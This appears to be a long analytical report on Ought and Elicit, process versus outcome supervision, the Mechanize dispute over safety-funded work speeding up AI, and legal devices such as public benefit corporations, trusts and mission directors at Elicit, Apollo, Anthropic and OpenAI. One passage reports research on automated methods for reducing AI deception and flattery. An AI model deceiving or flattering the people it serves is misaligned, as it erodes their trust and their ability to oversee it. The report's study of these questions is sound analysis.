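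Checking each step of an AI system's reasoning is better at catching faulty steps than at catching a bad overall plan. Suppose a ministry asks for the cheapest way to shorten hospital waiting lists, and the system proposes stricter rules for who may join them. Every step could be accurate, from the cost of each operation to the effect of the rules, and the plan could still leave sick people untreated. Checking the steps would help only if someone also checked whether shorter lists were the right goal.

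The participant also asked whether it would be enough for an AI to advise without acting. Ought didn't rely on this in the long run, because it saw little difference between advising and acting once an AI is very capable. But it thought AI that supported reasoning could help people manage a dangerous period in the meantime.

Another questioner worried about misuse, since a tool that improved reasoning could presumably help people plan military robots or persuasion campaigns. Stuhlmüller answered that a tool is usually less useful for a given purpose than one made for it, and that Ought could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit. The questioner wasn't convinced, arguing that a chess program is safe partly because it is narrow, whereas high-quality reasoning is close to the most general purpose a tool could have. That objection seems right about Ought's long-term aim, but it applies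 less to software used mostly to read medical trials.

Someone else feared that Elicit would help people find studies to support what they already believed. Ought said it had built a feature that looks for papers with opposing conclusions, and that it didn't rank papers higher for having more citations. Ought thought Elicit might at first be slightly more useful than other tools to people who deliberately looked for one-sided evidence, but probably not in the long run.

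When asked why it didn't work on alignment more directly, Ought said it hoped Elicit would be an "existence proof" of a safer way to do complex tasks, which others would then adopt out of self-interest. On this view, the project would do most of its good through others copying its methods, though this copying might also do harm.

### How reasoning models were trained instead

Developers have since trained reasoning models largely by checking outcomes, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. These models often write out their steps. If only the final answer earns a reward, the training doesn't check that the steps are sound or that the model used them, so it isn't process supervision, though it can look like it.

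Mechanize, founded in 2025 by former Epoch AI staff, sells training environments to the leading AI labs. An environment imitates a workplace and gives the model a task, such as fixing a faulty application. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) describes each environment as a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. The labs use the grades as rewards, so nobody has to supervise how the model does the task.

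Ought's bet on how labs would train their models has mostly failed so far. This limits the harm that could have come from others copying its methods, but it limits the good by about as much. Ought's prediction that training on outcomes would favour tasks with quick feedback has held up better. Stuhlmüller told investors in 2026 that AI was improving most slowly at decisions that nobody can check quickly.

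Elicit's website still presents process supervision as the way the company avoids adding to the risks from AI. It says Elicit prefers transparent systems with "bounded components" to large black-box models. Yet some of those components are now large models from other companies, such as Claude Opus 4.5, so the part of Ought's safety argument that depended on small models no longer fits the product very well. Elicit still supervises the process in a weaker sense, by fixing the order of the steps and recording them for users to check. This can help users catch a bad review, but it doesn't make the underlying model safer.

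Elicit also wants to coordinate "millions of AI workers" on important research and decisions. If it found a reliable way to do this, AI companies would have a clear use for the method in their own research. Outsiders could look for signs that labs had adopted it by comparing how they organise large teams of agents before and after Elicit publishes its designs.

### Safer methods that also pay

Elicit's staff later made a more commercial version of Ought's argument. People in AI safety often talk about an "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe as well as useful. Elicit's staff proposed looking for "alignment windfalls", which are safety measures that also improve a company's finances within three to twelve months. A safety measure that costs $1 million would be a windfall if it brought in $3 million of extra sales that year, but a tax if it brought in only $200,000.

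According to one argument, startups rarely plan more than a few months ahead and keep profitable discoveries secret, so a company that publicly showed large profits from a safer method could get others to adopt it without a new law or altruism. Elicit's staff offered their own product as the best example. Researchers stake their reputations on what they publish, so a tool that shows its reasoning should be worth more to them.

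The best-known precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* notes that nearly all the major AI companies use RLHF or a version with AI raters, and not necessarily because they care deeply about alignment. Elicit's staff also cited RLHF, which they thought easily paid for itself even though it accounted for an estimated 5–20% of the cost of one early OpenAI model.

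The argument leaves out that a windfall is profitable by definition, so it will usually speed up AI to some extent. RLHF, for example, helped turn language models into assistants that people would pay for, and their payments now help fund stronger models. A windfall could still be a good trade if it makes AI much safer and only slightly more profitable, but a company deciding whether to adopt it will mainly notice the profit.

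### A limit on the revenue route

The revenue route is the easiest to measure. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. If a reasoning tool spent $10 million a year on models, all of it with Anthropic, that would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

If AI progress were proportional to Anthropic's revenue, a year's worth of progress would arrive about 77 minutes early. This is an upper limit, and the real effect is probably much smaller, because part of the $10 million pays for the computing the tool uses, other labs also drive progress, and doubling a research budget doesn't usually double the results.

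Even 100 such tools would bring a year's progress forward by only about five days. The revenue might also attract investors, but if they value Anthropic at a fixed multiple of its revenue, the tool adds the same 0.015% to the valuation. The limit is higher for smaller providers. A $10 million customer would matter a great deal to a lab with revenue of $100 million.

None of this accounts for copied methods. A lab can use a published idea without paying for it, so the inventor's spending on model calls does not indicate how much the idea speeds up AI. If a charity that bought no model calls published a method that made AI progress 1% faster, the effect would be about 68 times the upper limit for the $10 million customer. A benchmark or a departing employee could also have a large effect without showing up in any provider's revenue.

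### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu left with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil to start Mechanize. According to Arab Times, their stated aim was "the full automation of all work". They planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to train AI systems to do people's jobs.

dev.ua reports how Besiroglu worked out the size of the market, by adding up everyone's pay. This came to about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Besiroglu later said the company would focus on office work, since manual jobs would require robots.

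The announcement drew enough criticism that Fortune covered it in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). One critic expressed huge respect for Epoch's founders but was sad to see them do this. An Epoch director joked about getting "a comms crisis" as a birthday present.

Many effective altruists had thought of Epoch as part of the AI safety movement, and it had raised money and recruited staff among them. Some objected that Mechanize would bring dangerous AI closer. Others were more concerned about what Epoch owed its donors. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025, and an organisation's views can change a lot in that time. One critic asked whether it should return or pass on unspent grants that donors would no longer make. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's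 benchmarks.

Defenders answered that Epoch studied AI and had never promised to slow it down. The three founders had also argued publicly against the usual case for AI risk, so nobody should have been surprised that they acted on their beliefs. A Mechanize investor said the founders had engaged with that case more than most people, and was more worried about labs that wanted to build something like a data centre full of geniuses than about AI that did ordinary jobs. Others thought one ambitious startup was unlikely to make much difference.

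Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed and said the staff held a range of views. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance he supported faster development, partly so that people close to him could benefit from it. He pointed out that writers far more worried than he was relied on Epoch's data.

Epoch's main funder, Coefficient Giving, kept supporting it, so it evidently still thought the data worth paying for.

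Mechanize quickly became valuable. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reports in *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) that it raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. Its backers included Stripe's Patrick Collison and Quora's Adam D'Angelo. In May, Mechanize released a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch.

By August, Google was negotiating to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Dina puts the proposed price at more than $1.5 billion, for a company of about 35 people. Google's likely motive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), is that most people consider its coding agents worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the proposed terms, Mechanize would keep its technology and could license it to others. Google had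 completed a deal by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile shows a move to Google DeepMind in August.

The dispute is the best evidence that safety-funded work can speed up AI in general through its staff and through training data. People who had worked at a largely donor-funded nonprofit made training material for the leading labs, and one of the largest labs then agreed to hire some of them. Some commenters' prediction that Mechanize would make little difference looks less persuasive now that Google has made a deal with the company.

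It is much harder to say how far Mechanize sped up AI, because without it the labs would have bought training environments from other suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that Deeptune, which builds "training gyms" for AI agents, raised $43 million in March 2026. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* describes talks that would value another supplier, Fleet, at about $750 million.

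Still, Google seems to have thought Mechanize was unusual. In May 2026 it agreed to pay roughly $100 million for a licence and more than 20 researchers from another startup, Contextual, or at most about $5 million per researcher, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). At $1.5 billion, Mechanize would have cost about $43 million per employee even if all 35 had moved. The licences may account for much of the difference, but Google presumably didn't expect to get the same thing from another supplier.

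It seems fair to count some of Mechanize's effect as a downside of funding Epoch, though how much is very uncertain. Mechanize's founders might have started a similar company, or joined a lab, if Epoch had never existed. But Epoch gave them several years of practice at measuring what AI can do, and a reputation that probably helped them raise money.

### When AI researchers use the tool

AI researchers can also use a literature assistant to build stronger AI. Ought addressed this objection in its theory of change, an April 2022 account of how its work would do good. It expected Elicit to produce more and better thinking about catastrophic risks and to move AI towards safer methods. It accepted that Elicit might also make AI somewhat more powerful in general, but argued that a tool useful enough to speed up AI a lot would be just as useful for safety research. To improve the balance, Ought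 planned to focus on safety researchers, which it admitted it was "not doing very well" at the time.

To reduce risk overall, a tool has to help safety research or governments more than it helps AI development. If dangerous AI is ten years away and a tool makes both AI research and safety research 2% faster, the dangerous AI arrives after about 9.8 years. By then, safety researchers have done as much work as they would have done in ten years without the tool, but governments have had about ten weeks less to pass laws and set up regulators.

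The person who raised the objection was still uneasy, for a similar reason. They argued that powerful people seldom do enough even about risks they can foresee, such as pandemics, so better planning might not make them more careful. Stuhlmüller replied that Ought's position was only its current guess, and that Ought would study how people used Elicit and change its plans if the costs outweighed the benefits.

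A study of whether these tools speed up AI would need to establish who uses them. In 2022, users told Ought that Elicit saved them one or two hours a week. If 2,000 AI developers each saved an hour and a half a week, they would save 3,000 hours in total, the working time of 75 full-time employees. That would matter if they all worked at leading labs. Most of Elicit's users probably don't, and those who do have many other AI tools that would save them some of the same time.

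Tools that help AI researchers can also improve safety directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviour and largely preserved the models' general abilities. This supports Ought's hope that research tools can improve safety, but not its bet on supervising the reasoning process, because the AI systems were working to improve scores on public benchmarks. The result may not extend to safety problems that nobody can score.

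### Can a startup be good for safety?

In 2025, the Mechanize dispute led one of the people behind Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, to start the discussion *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* Founders were getting contradictory advice about their plans, sometimes from the same person a month apart.

One commenter claimed that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good. The commenter later limited this claim to companies that build frontier general models, and thought that narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up general AI were probably good. Other participants mentioned an argument against AI startups of any kind, which is that they draw more investment into the field.

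Habryka was more positive. He argued that almost all startups are good for the world, and that the exceptions are mostly those trying to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. But he warned that safety-minded founders are most likely to start these companies, because they take such technologies more seriously than other people do and can profit from being early. He thought it wasn't obvious whether Elicit was good or bad on balance, but he didn't think it was bringing powerful AI much closer or making its arrival more sudden.

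After the first commenter's correction, the two positions are quite close. Both sides accept that useful, narrow products are probably fine, and both worry about general AI. They would disagree about Elicit only over how narrow it is. A search engine for medical studies is clearly narrow, but Elicit is meant to become a general-purpose tool for research and reasoning. Habryka's judgement also dates from 2025, before Elicit released its research agents, so the current product should be reassessed.

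### Does it matter who pays?

Whether a builder is a nonprofit or a company affects some routes to faster AI much more than others. Methods probably spread faster from nonprofits, because publishing is often part of their purpose, while companies have reasons to keep discoveries secret. Elicit has published less general research since it became a company, which is a loss to the public but has probably also given AI labs less to copy.

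A company is likely to spend more on models because it can raise money to grow, but a nonprofit that spent the same amount would have the same effect per user. Whether an organisation supplies labs with training data depends more on what it is willing to sell than on whether it is a nonprofit. Epoch worked for OpenAI despite being a nonprofit, and a nonprofit that publishes a dataset gives it to every lab. A donor can attach conditions to a grant, such as keeping test questions private, though a company could promise its customers the same.

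Nonprofits can't offer shares to keep their staff, and the Mechanize founders left one. Companies can offer shares, but their investors eventually want to sell, and the highest bidder may be a large AI lab. A lab can also hire a company's researchers without buying the company, as Google did with Contextual. Either way, the lab could use a venture-funded reasoning tool's years of work on careful reasoning to build its next model.

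One participant in the startup discussion suggested that a startup could weaken its incentive to grow regardless of the consequences by selling someone the option to buy it for $1 billion. Its owners would then gain nothing from making it worth more than that. Another objected that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits hadn't worked. The first replied that OpenAI had a reason to aim far above the cap, since investors would get their full 100-fold return only if the company did extremely well. The option avoids that problem, but a venture fund that needs a few enormous successes would have little reason to invest.

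Funding also affects who uses the tool. As a nonprofit, Ought didn't have to succeed commercially, so it could favour altruistic users and safety researchers. Elicit has to sell to people who can pay, and has found many of them at drug companies. This makes Elicit less useful for AI policy than Ought had hoped, but it also means much of Elicit's effort goes into something other than helping people build AI.

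### What the world loses if nobody builds them

Avoiding every capabilities externality would also mean giving up the tools' benefits, so the size of each externality matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an extra year to prepare for very powerful AI would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Bringing such AI forward by 77 minutes would then raise that chance by about one in 680,000. To compensate, a tool that spends $10 million a year on models would have to reduce the risk by at least that much each year or do enough good elsewhere.

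That seems achievable. Better treatment guidelines could help thousands of patients, and a single good decision about AI policy could easily be worth more than 77 minutes. If publishing a method brought powerful AI forward by 1% of a year, or nearly four days, it would raise the risk by one in 10,000. The inventors would need a much better reason to publish, especially if the method helped AI agents plan in general and did little for safety.

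If someone else would build the tool anyway, a careful founder who stays out of the field prevents little of the harm, and users may end up with a version whose makers never considered that harm. But the founder also adds less benefit by building it, since most users would still have got something similar. The case for going ahead is strongest when nobody else would build the tool, as with one that helps a regulator check a lab's safety claims, and when the founder can keep any method with wider uses private.

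## Legal protections for a company's mission

A founder can keep a risky method private or let students use a tool for free, but a later board can reverse either decision. Founders who want these decisions to last have to build them into the company's legal structure, and they have the most freedom to do this before outside investors hold shares. For a tool that began in a charity, that means during the spin-out.

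### How a charity sells its own project

An American charity can't give a valuable project to the staff who built it, because its assets must keep serving its charitable purpose. It has to sell the project for roughly what it is worth. The founders shouldn't decide on the sale themselves, because they should want a high price as leaders of the charity but a low one as owners of the new company.

When Ought sold Elicit in 2023, three directors with no conflict of interest in the new company made the decision: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They had advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation of the intellectual property. Apollo Research operated inside another charity, its fiscal sponsor, until January 2026. According to Apollo Research (2026), an outside firm valued the intellectual property and the new company bought it at that value.

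Nobody can value an unproven tool precisely. Suppose a tool will either become worth $100 million or fail completely. An appraiser who gives it a 10% chance of success would value it at about $10 million, while one who gives it 5% would value it at about $5 million, and neither is obviously wrong. If investors are buying shares in the new company at about the same time, the price they pay provides a useful second estimate.

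The company can pay the charity in cash or in shares. If what the charity is selling is valued at $2 million, the cash could fund a small team testing reasoning tools for a few years. If the new company is worth $20 million, the charity could instead take a 10% stake. Later share issues might shrink the stake to 6%, which would bring in $30 million if the company sold for $500 million and nothing if it failed. Ought took a stake in Elicit, and its directors thought the sale was financially prudent as well as good for the mission. Apollo's announcement mentions no stake for the charity.

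Shares let a charity benefit from what its donors paid for, but they also give it an investor's interests. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years and said it might resume its activities if Elicit performed well and returned profits to investors. Ought therefore has a financial reason to welcome richer customers for Elicit. Most of Ought's staff had also moved to Elicit, which left few people at the charity to notice if the company drifted from its mission.

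Apollo hadn't settled its charity's future when it announced the change. It planned to spend the remaining money on the charity's mission, for instance by supporting research on how to test AI models. Donors were also going to keep funding its policy work and some of its research, so they still have some influence. Apollo had been telling foundations since 2023 that it might become a company. A donor who hears this in advance can ask for conditions on a grant, such as keeping any code it pays for public after a spin-out.

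### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Elicit and Apollo both became public benefit corporations. Delaware's version of this form matters most because most venture-backed American startups register there. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter has only eight sections.

The directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit and the people affected is very easy to meet. They only have to inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest, and avoid decisions that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could give the mission most of the weight in one decision and almost none in the next without breaking the law. Getting the balance wrong doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the directors had a conflict or the charter sets a stricter rule. This usually protects them from paying damages.

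At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement on its public benefit. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board picks the standards, so a company that makes a literature assistant could report how many reviews its users completed and leave out how many studies the tool missed. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use an outside standard, although its charter can require both.

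Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which is $2 million of stock in a company worth $100 million. Ordinary companies have no such minimum for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, according to H2O, a library of open legal casebooks.

Once a PBC lists on a stock exchange, shareholders with $2 million of shares can sue, even if that is far less than 2% of the company. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026, about 22,500 shares would have been enough, whereas 2% of the company would have cost roughly $30 billion. Suing a private company gets harder as it grows, because a 2% stake becomes more expensive.

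Under these rules, the directors owe no duty to the users or patients whom the public benefit is supposed to help. Delaware's attorney general can't sue a PBC for drifting from its mission. Nevada's attorney general can, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. A founder who wants a public official to be able to enforce the mission could therefore register in Nevada.

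A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required two-thirds of the shares to approve a charter amendment or merger that dropped the status. Legislators removed that rule in 2020. The board can now propose an ordinary charter amendment, which holders of a majority of the voting shares can approve. Founders who want a higher threshold have to write one into the charter.

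The Delaware General Assembly originally gave some shareholders the right to a court-set price for their shares if they objected to their ordinary company becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). This right protected investors who didn't want the new mission, rather than the mission itself.

### A sale that would end free access

Suppose a PBC makes a literature assistant with 400,000 users, 380,000 of them on the free plan. The company's charter promises to help people reason well. A publisher offers $300 million for the company and intends to close the free plan. A software firm offers $260 million and would keep the plan for five years.

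Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company for cash generally have to seek the best price, but a PBC's directors may take the software firm's lower offer. The $40 million difference is about $105 per free user, or $21 for each of the five years. If the board thinks a year of access is worth more than $21 to each user and the people who benefit from their work, it has a good reason to choose the software firm.

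The directors could also choose the publisher's offer. The charter doesn't mention free access, and the publisher's full-text articles might help the remaining users reason better. If the directors study both offers carefully and have no conflict of interest, a court would probably accept either decision.

| Who might object to the publisher's offer | What they could do |
|---|---|
| A student on the free plan | Complain publicly |
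| A donor to the original charity | Nothing, unless the grant came with conditions that still apply |
| An engineer with 0.5% of the shares | Vote against it, and sue if others with another 1.5% join in |
| The charity, with a stake that has shrunk from 3% to 1.8% | The same, with another 0.2% |
| A venture fund with 15% | Vote against it or sue alone, though the publisher's offer is worth $6 million more to the fund |

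The charity could have sued alone when the company was small, but it lost that right because the company issued more shares, as nearly every venture-backed company does.

Shareholders would have to approve either sale, and venture investors often hold a separate veto, so investors could block the software firm's offer much more easily than free users could block the publisher's. After buying all the shares, the publisher could immediately drop the company's PBC status. The software firm could also break its promise, unless the sale contract gave someone outside the company the right to enforce it.

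A more specific charter would help. If it committed the company to free search of published medical research, the publisher's plan would clearly conflict with the stated benefit. A future majority could still amend that commitment, so founders who want more protection have to give power to someone other than the ordinary shareholders.

### Directors and trustees with a duty to the mission

Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors, who must be independent of both the company and its funders. Their mandate lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts about AI. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement and can grow to six, so mission directors will hold a third of the votes at either size.

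Mission directors are better informed than most others responsible for protecting a company's mission, because directors can normally inspect the company's records and hear about a proposed sale before the public does. But Apollo's two mission directors can't block a sale that all the other directors support. The announcement also doesn't say who appoints or removes them. If ordinary shareholders do, they may remove a director who obstructs a profitable deal.

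The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried a much stronger version. When its founders sold the company to Unilever in 2000, Unilever agreed to share control with independent directors whom it couldn't remove and who chose their own successors. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (2026), law professor Jesse Fried calls the arrangement a "spectacular failure". Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting its political activism, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever evidently still had a lot of power over the company despite the independent directors.

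Fried objects that such directors answer to nobody. They may own few or no shares, so a bad decision costs them little, and Fried doubts that the public will gain what investors lose. This worry is reasonable for a mission as vague as benefiting humanity, but it applies less to a narrow duty, such as keeping medical search free, because outsiders can see whether the directors are carrying it out.

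A trust that elects most of a company's directors has more power than a few reserved seats. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share, Class T, with no claim on profits. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the original design, which they drafted as Anthropic's outside lawyers, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who have chosen their successors since. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company about appointments.

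The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of the four needs an additional approval, so the trust may not be able to fill a majority of seats on its own. Its four current trustees include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The fifth trustee position was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

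Trustees can ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. Trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

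Vacancies can also weaken the trust. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties, so for several months the trust's directors could have lost a vote they should have been able to win.

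The 2023 design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. Only the company and large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust in court. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

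### Founders' votes and nonprofit control

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The share carries no right to profits, and it keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many ordinary shares Anthropic issues.

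Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the founders could lose the voting control their special share gives them. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. Employees have another class of shares, which can vote only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes this class as a way to break ties on some corporate issues.

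This arrangement is effective against a hostile buyer because founders who run a company don't have to ask anyone for information. But it protects the founders' judgement, so it protects the mission only as long as they want to pursue it. If they decided to sell the literature assistant to the publisher, their special share would make the sale easier.

Investors often accept unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. (That doesn't show that founder control raises returns, since founders of sought-after companies can demand it more easily.)

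Limiting an investor's votes doesn't remove other kinds of pressure on a company. Google and Amazon together own about 28% of Anthropic, in shares without a general vote. But suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner stresses that the existence of these rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A small company that makes a reasoning tool could be in a similar position if a model provider bought non-voting shares in it and also supplied half its computing on credit.

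OpenAI relies on control by a nonprofit. In October 2025, it turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. Despite this minority stake, the foundation can appoint and remove every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

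The foundation gets much of its information through directors who also sit on the company's board. Sitting on both boards may make them sympathetic to the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano, one of the three directors who approved the sale of Elicit, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's meetings without a vote.

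The foundation also benefits when the company makes money. It has announced $25 billion for health programmes, disease research and making society more resilient to AI, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* predicts that income from the business will pay for this. If the committee halts a release, it may therefore reduce the money available for medical research. OpenAI can't on its own change its agreement with California, but a future attorney general could agree to loosen it.

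### Return caps and open releases

A cap on returns limits what investors can earn and sends the rest to a charity. Enforcing it takes someone who can check the accounts, not a guardian who makes good decisions. If Elicit's 2025 investors had accepted a cap of three times their $22 million investment, they would reach it in a $500 million sale of the company, on the earlier assumptions about their stake. In a $1.67 billion sale, they would get $66 million instead of $220 million, and the charity would receive the other $154 million.

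A low cap on investors' returns would remove much of the reason to chase richer customers, as would an option to buy the company at a fixed price, but most venture funds would refuse it. A much higher cap would be easier to accept but would have little effect. With a 100-fold cap, the same investors wouldn't reach the limit until Elicit sold for about $16.7 billion.

A company can renegotiate away a cap on its investors' returns, and it is most likely to do so when it needs money. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" company and then to a public benefit corporation. If a small company promised returns above the cap to a charity, the charity would need a contractual right to refuse such a change. Otherwise the company and its investors could cancel the promise without the charity's consent.

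Open code and data offer a different kind of protection, because they can outlast the company. If a company has released its literature assistant under a standard open-source licence, a new owner can stop publishing updates but can't take back the copies that universities already have. Using those copies doesn't require a board seat or inside information. Ought's public code gives Elicit's users a little of this protection, but it doesn't cover anything Elicit has built privately since.

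Someone would still have to run the software. At a hypothetical 50 cents per user per month for computing and an up-to-date index, a replacement service for 380,000 free users would cost about $2.3 million a year. Test sets are cheaper to maintain. A university could use a public list of eligible studies from 50 reviews to check whether the assistant got worse under its new owner, at least until developers started training models on the list.

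A company could also deposit its current code with a third party, which would release it if the free plan closed. The publisher would then get less for its extra $40 million, since closing the plan would create a free competitor. But any buyer would pay less for the company, even one who didn't intend to close the plan.

### Does any of this survive financial pressure?

The most direct comparison is *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a November 2026 report by law professor Maroussia Lévesque for the AI Now Institute, an independent research institute. It compares what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say about benefiting humanity with what they do. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust, and OpenAI has changed its form more than once. Lévesque uses these differences between companies and over time to examine whether a company's structure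 affects its conduct.

Lévesque finds that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when money and mission conflict. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), an advance summary of the report, adds that these structures "cannot withstand financial pressure" and that stock-market listings make the problem worse. A listing does give outsiders some advantages, because a public company has to disclose more, campaigners can buy its shares, and the bar for suing a PBC is lower if it is listed.

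The comparison with Google is useful because if a company with no special structure behaves much like the others, their structures probably have little effect. But comparing three companies can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of their enormous need for capital, and Lévesque's sample doesn't include a lab with a strong trust and modest costs. It is also hard to tell from a company's conduct what its structure prevented, such as a release that executives dropped because they expected the board to object. Bloomberg Government is more favourable, arguing that the different structures of Anthropic and OpenAI may shape how they respond to controversial military contracts.

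The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 fits Lévesque's conclusion better, since employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later. But an independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so the case isn't evidence that investors defeated a safety decision.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is harder to fit into Lévesque's account. Financial pressure pushed the company towards a more ordinary structure, and earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly distributing grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware stopped this change partway. After their reviews, the nonprofit kept its power over the whole board and gained the explicit right to halt releases. Aprill considers this result stronger than the earlier proposals.

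They could do so because attorneys general oversee charities' assets. PBC law alone would not have given Delaware's attorney general the same leverage. A project that spins out of its charity completely loses most of that oversight, which is an important drawback.

It is still unclear how well the concessions work. Under OpenAI's own safety framework, Altman or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the foundation's committee has to step in if it disagrees. Aprill warns that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company governs itself when it has to publish so little. Lévesque claims that structure alone doesn't make companies keep their promises. The concessions support that claim as much as they challenge it, because OpenAI made them to officials who could have taken it to court.

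### What a company of Elicit's size can use

Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. A company with obligations that large has to satisfy its investors and suppliers. Elicit rents its models and raised $22 million in its last announced round. If its subscriptions cover its costs, it can refuse an investor's demands and keep operating, so a trust or a mission director might protect its mission better than it would a large lab's.

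A small organization has fewer people watching it. Journalists read Anthropic's filings closely, while a private public benefit corporation may send its benefit statement only to shareholders. An attorney general is unlikely to spend months negotiating over a charity's sale of a small software project.

Small companies may depend on their staff even more than OpenAI does. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI startups are unusually reliant on scarce talent and on large technology companies' resources. It recommends paying attention to everyone who holds equity, including employees. In the example sale, the engineer with 0.5% would receive $200,000 more from the publisher than from the software firm, which gives one of the few people who could help bring a lawsuit a good reason not to.

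The table applies each device to that sale. The ratings are judgements, and the charity's veto is a small-company version of nonprofit control.

| Device | Would it stop the publisher? | Main cost to a small company |
|---|---|---|
| PBC status | No, but it lets directors refuse | A statement every two years |
| Mission directors with a third of the seats | Only if they persuade others | Finding independent people with time to spare |
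| A trust that elects most directors | Probably, if those directors object | Legal fees, several good trustees, fewer willing investors |
| A founders' voting share | Only if the founders want to | Bad founders become hard to remove |
| A charity's veto over ending free access | Yes, while the charity keeps it | A lower price from investors and buyers |
| A cap on returns | No, but investors may gain less by selling high | Most venture funds refuse |
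| Open code and data | No, but someone else could restart the service | Rivals can copy the product |

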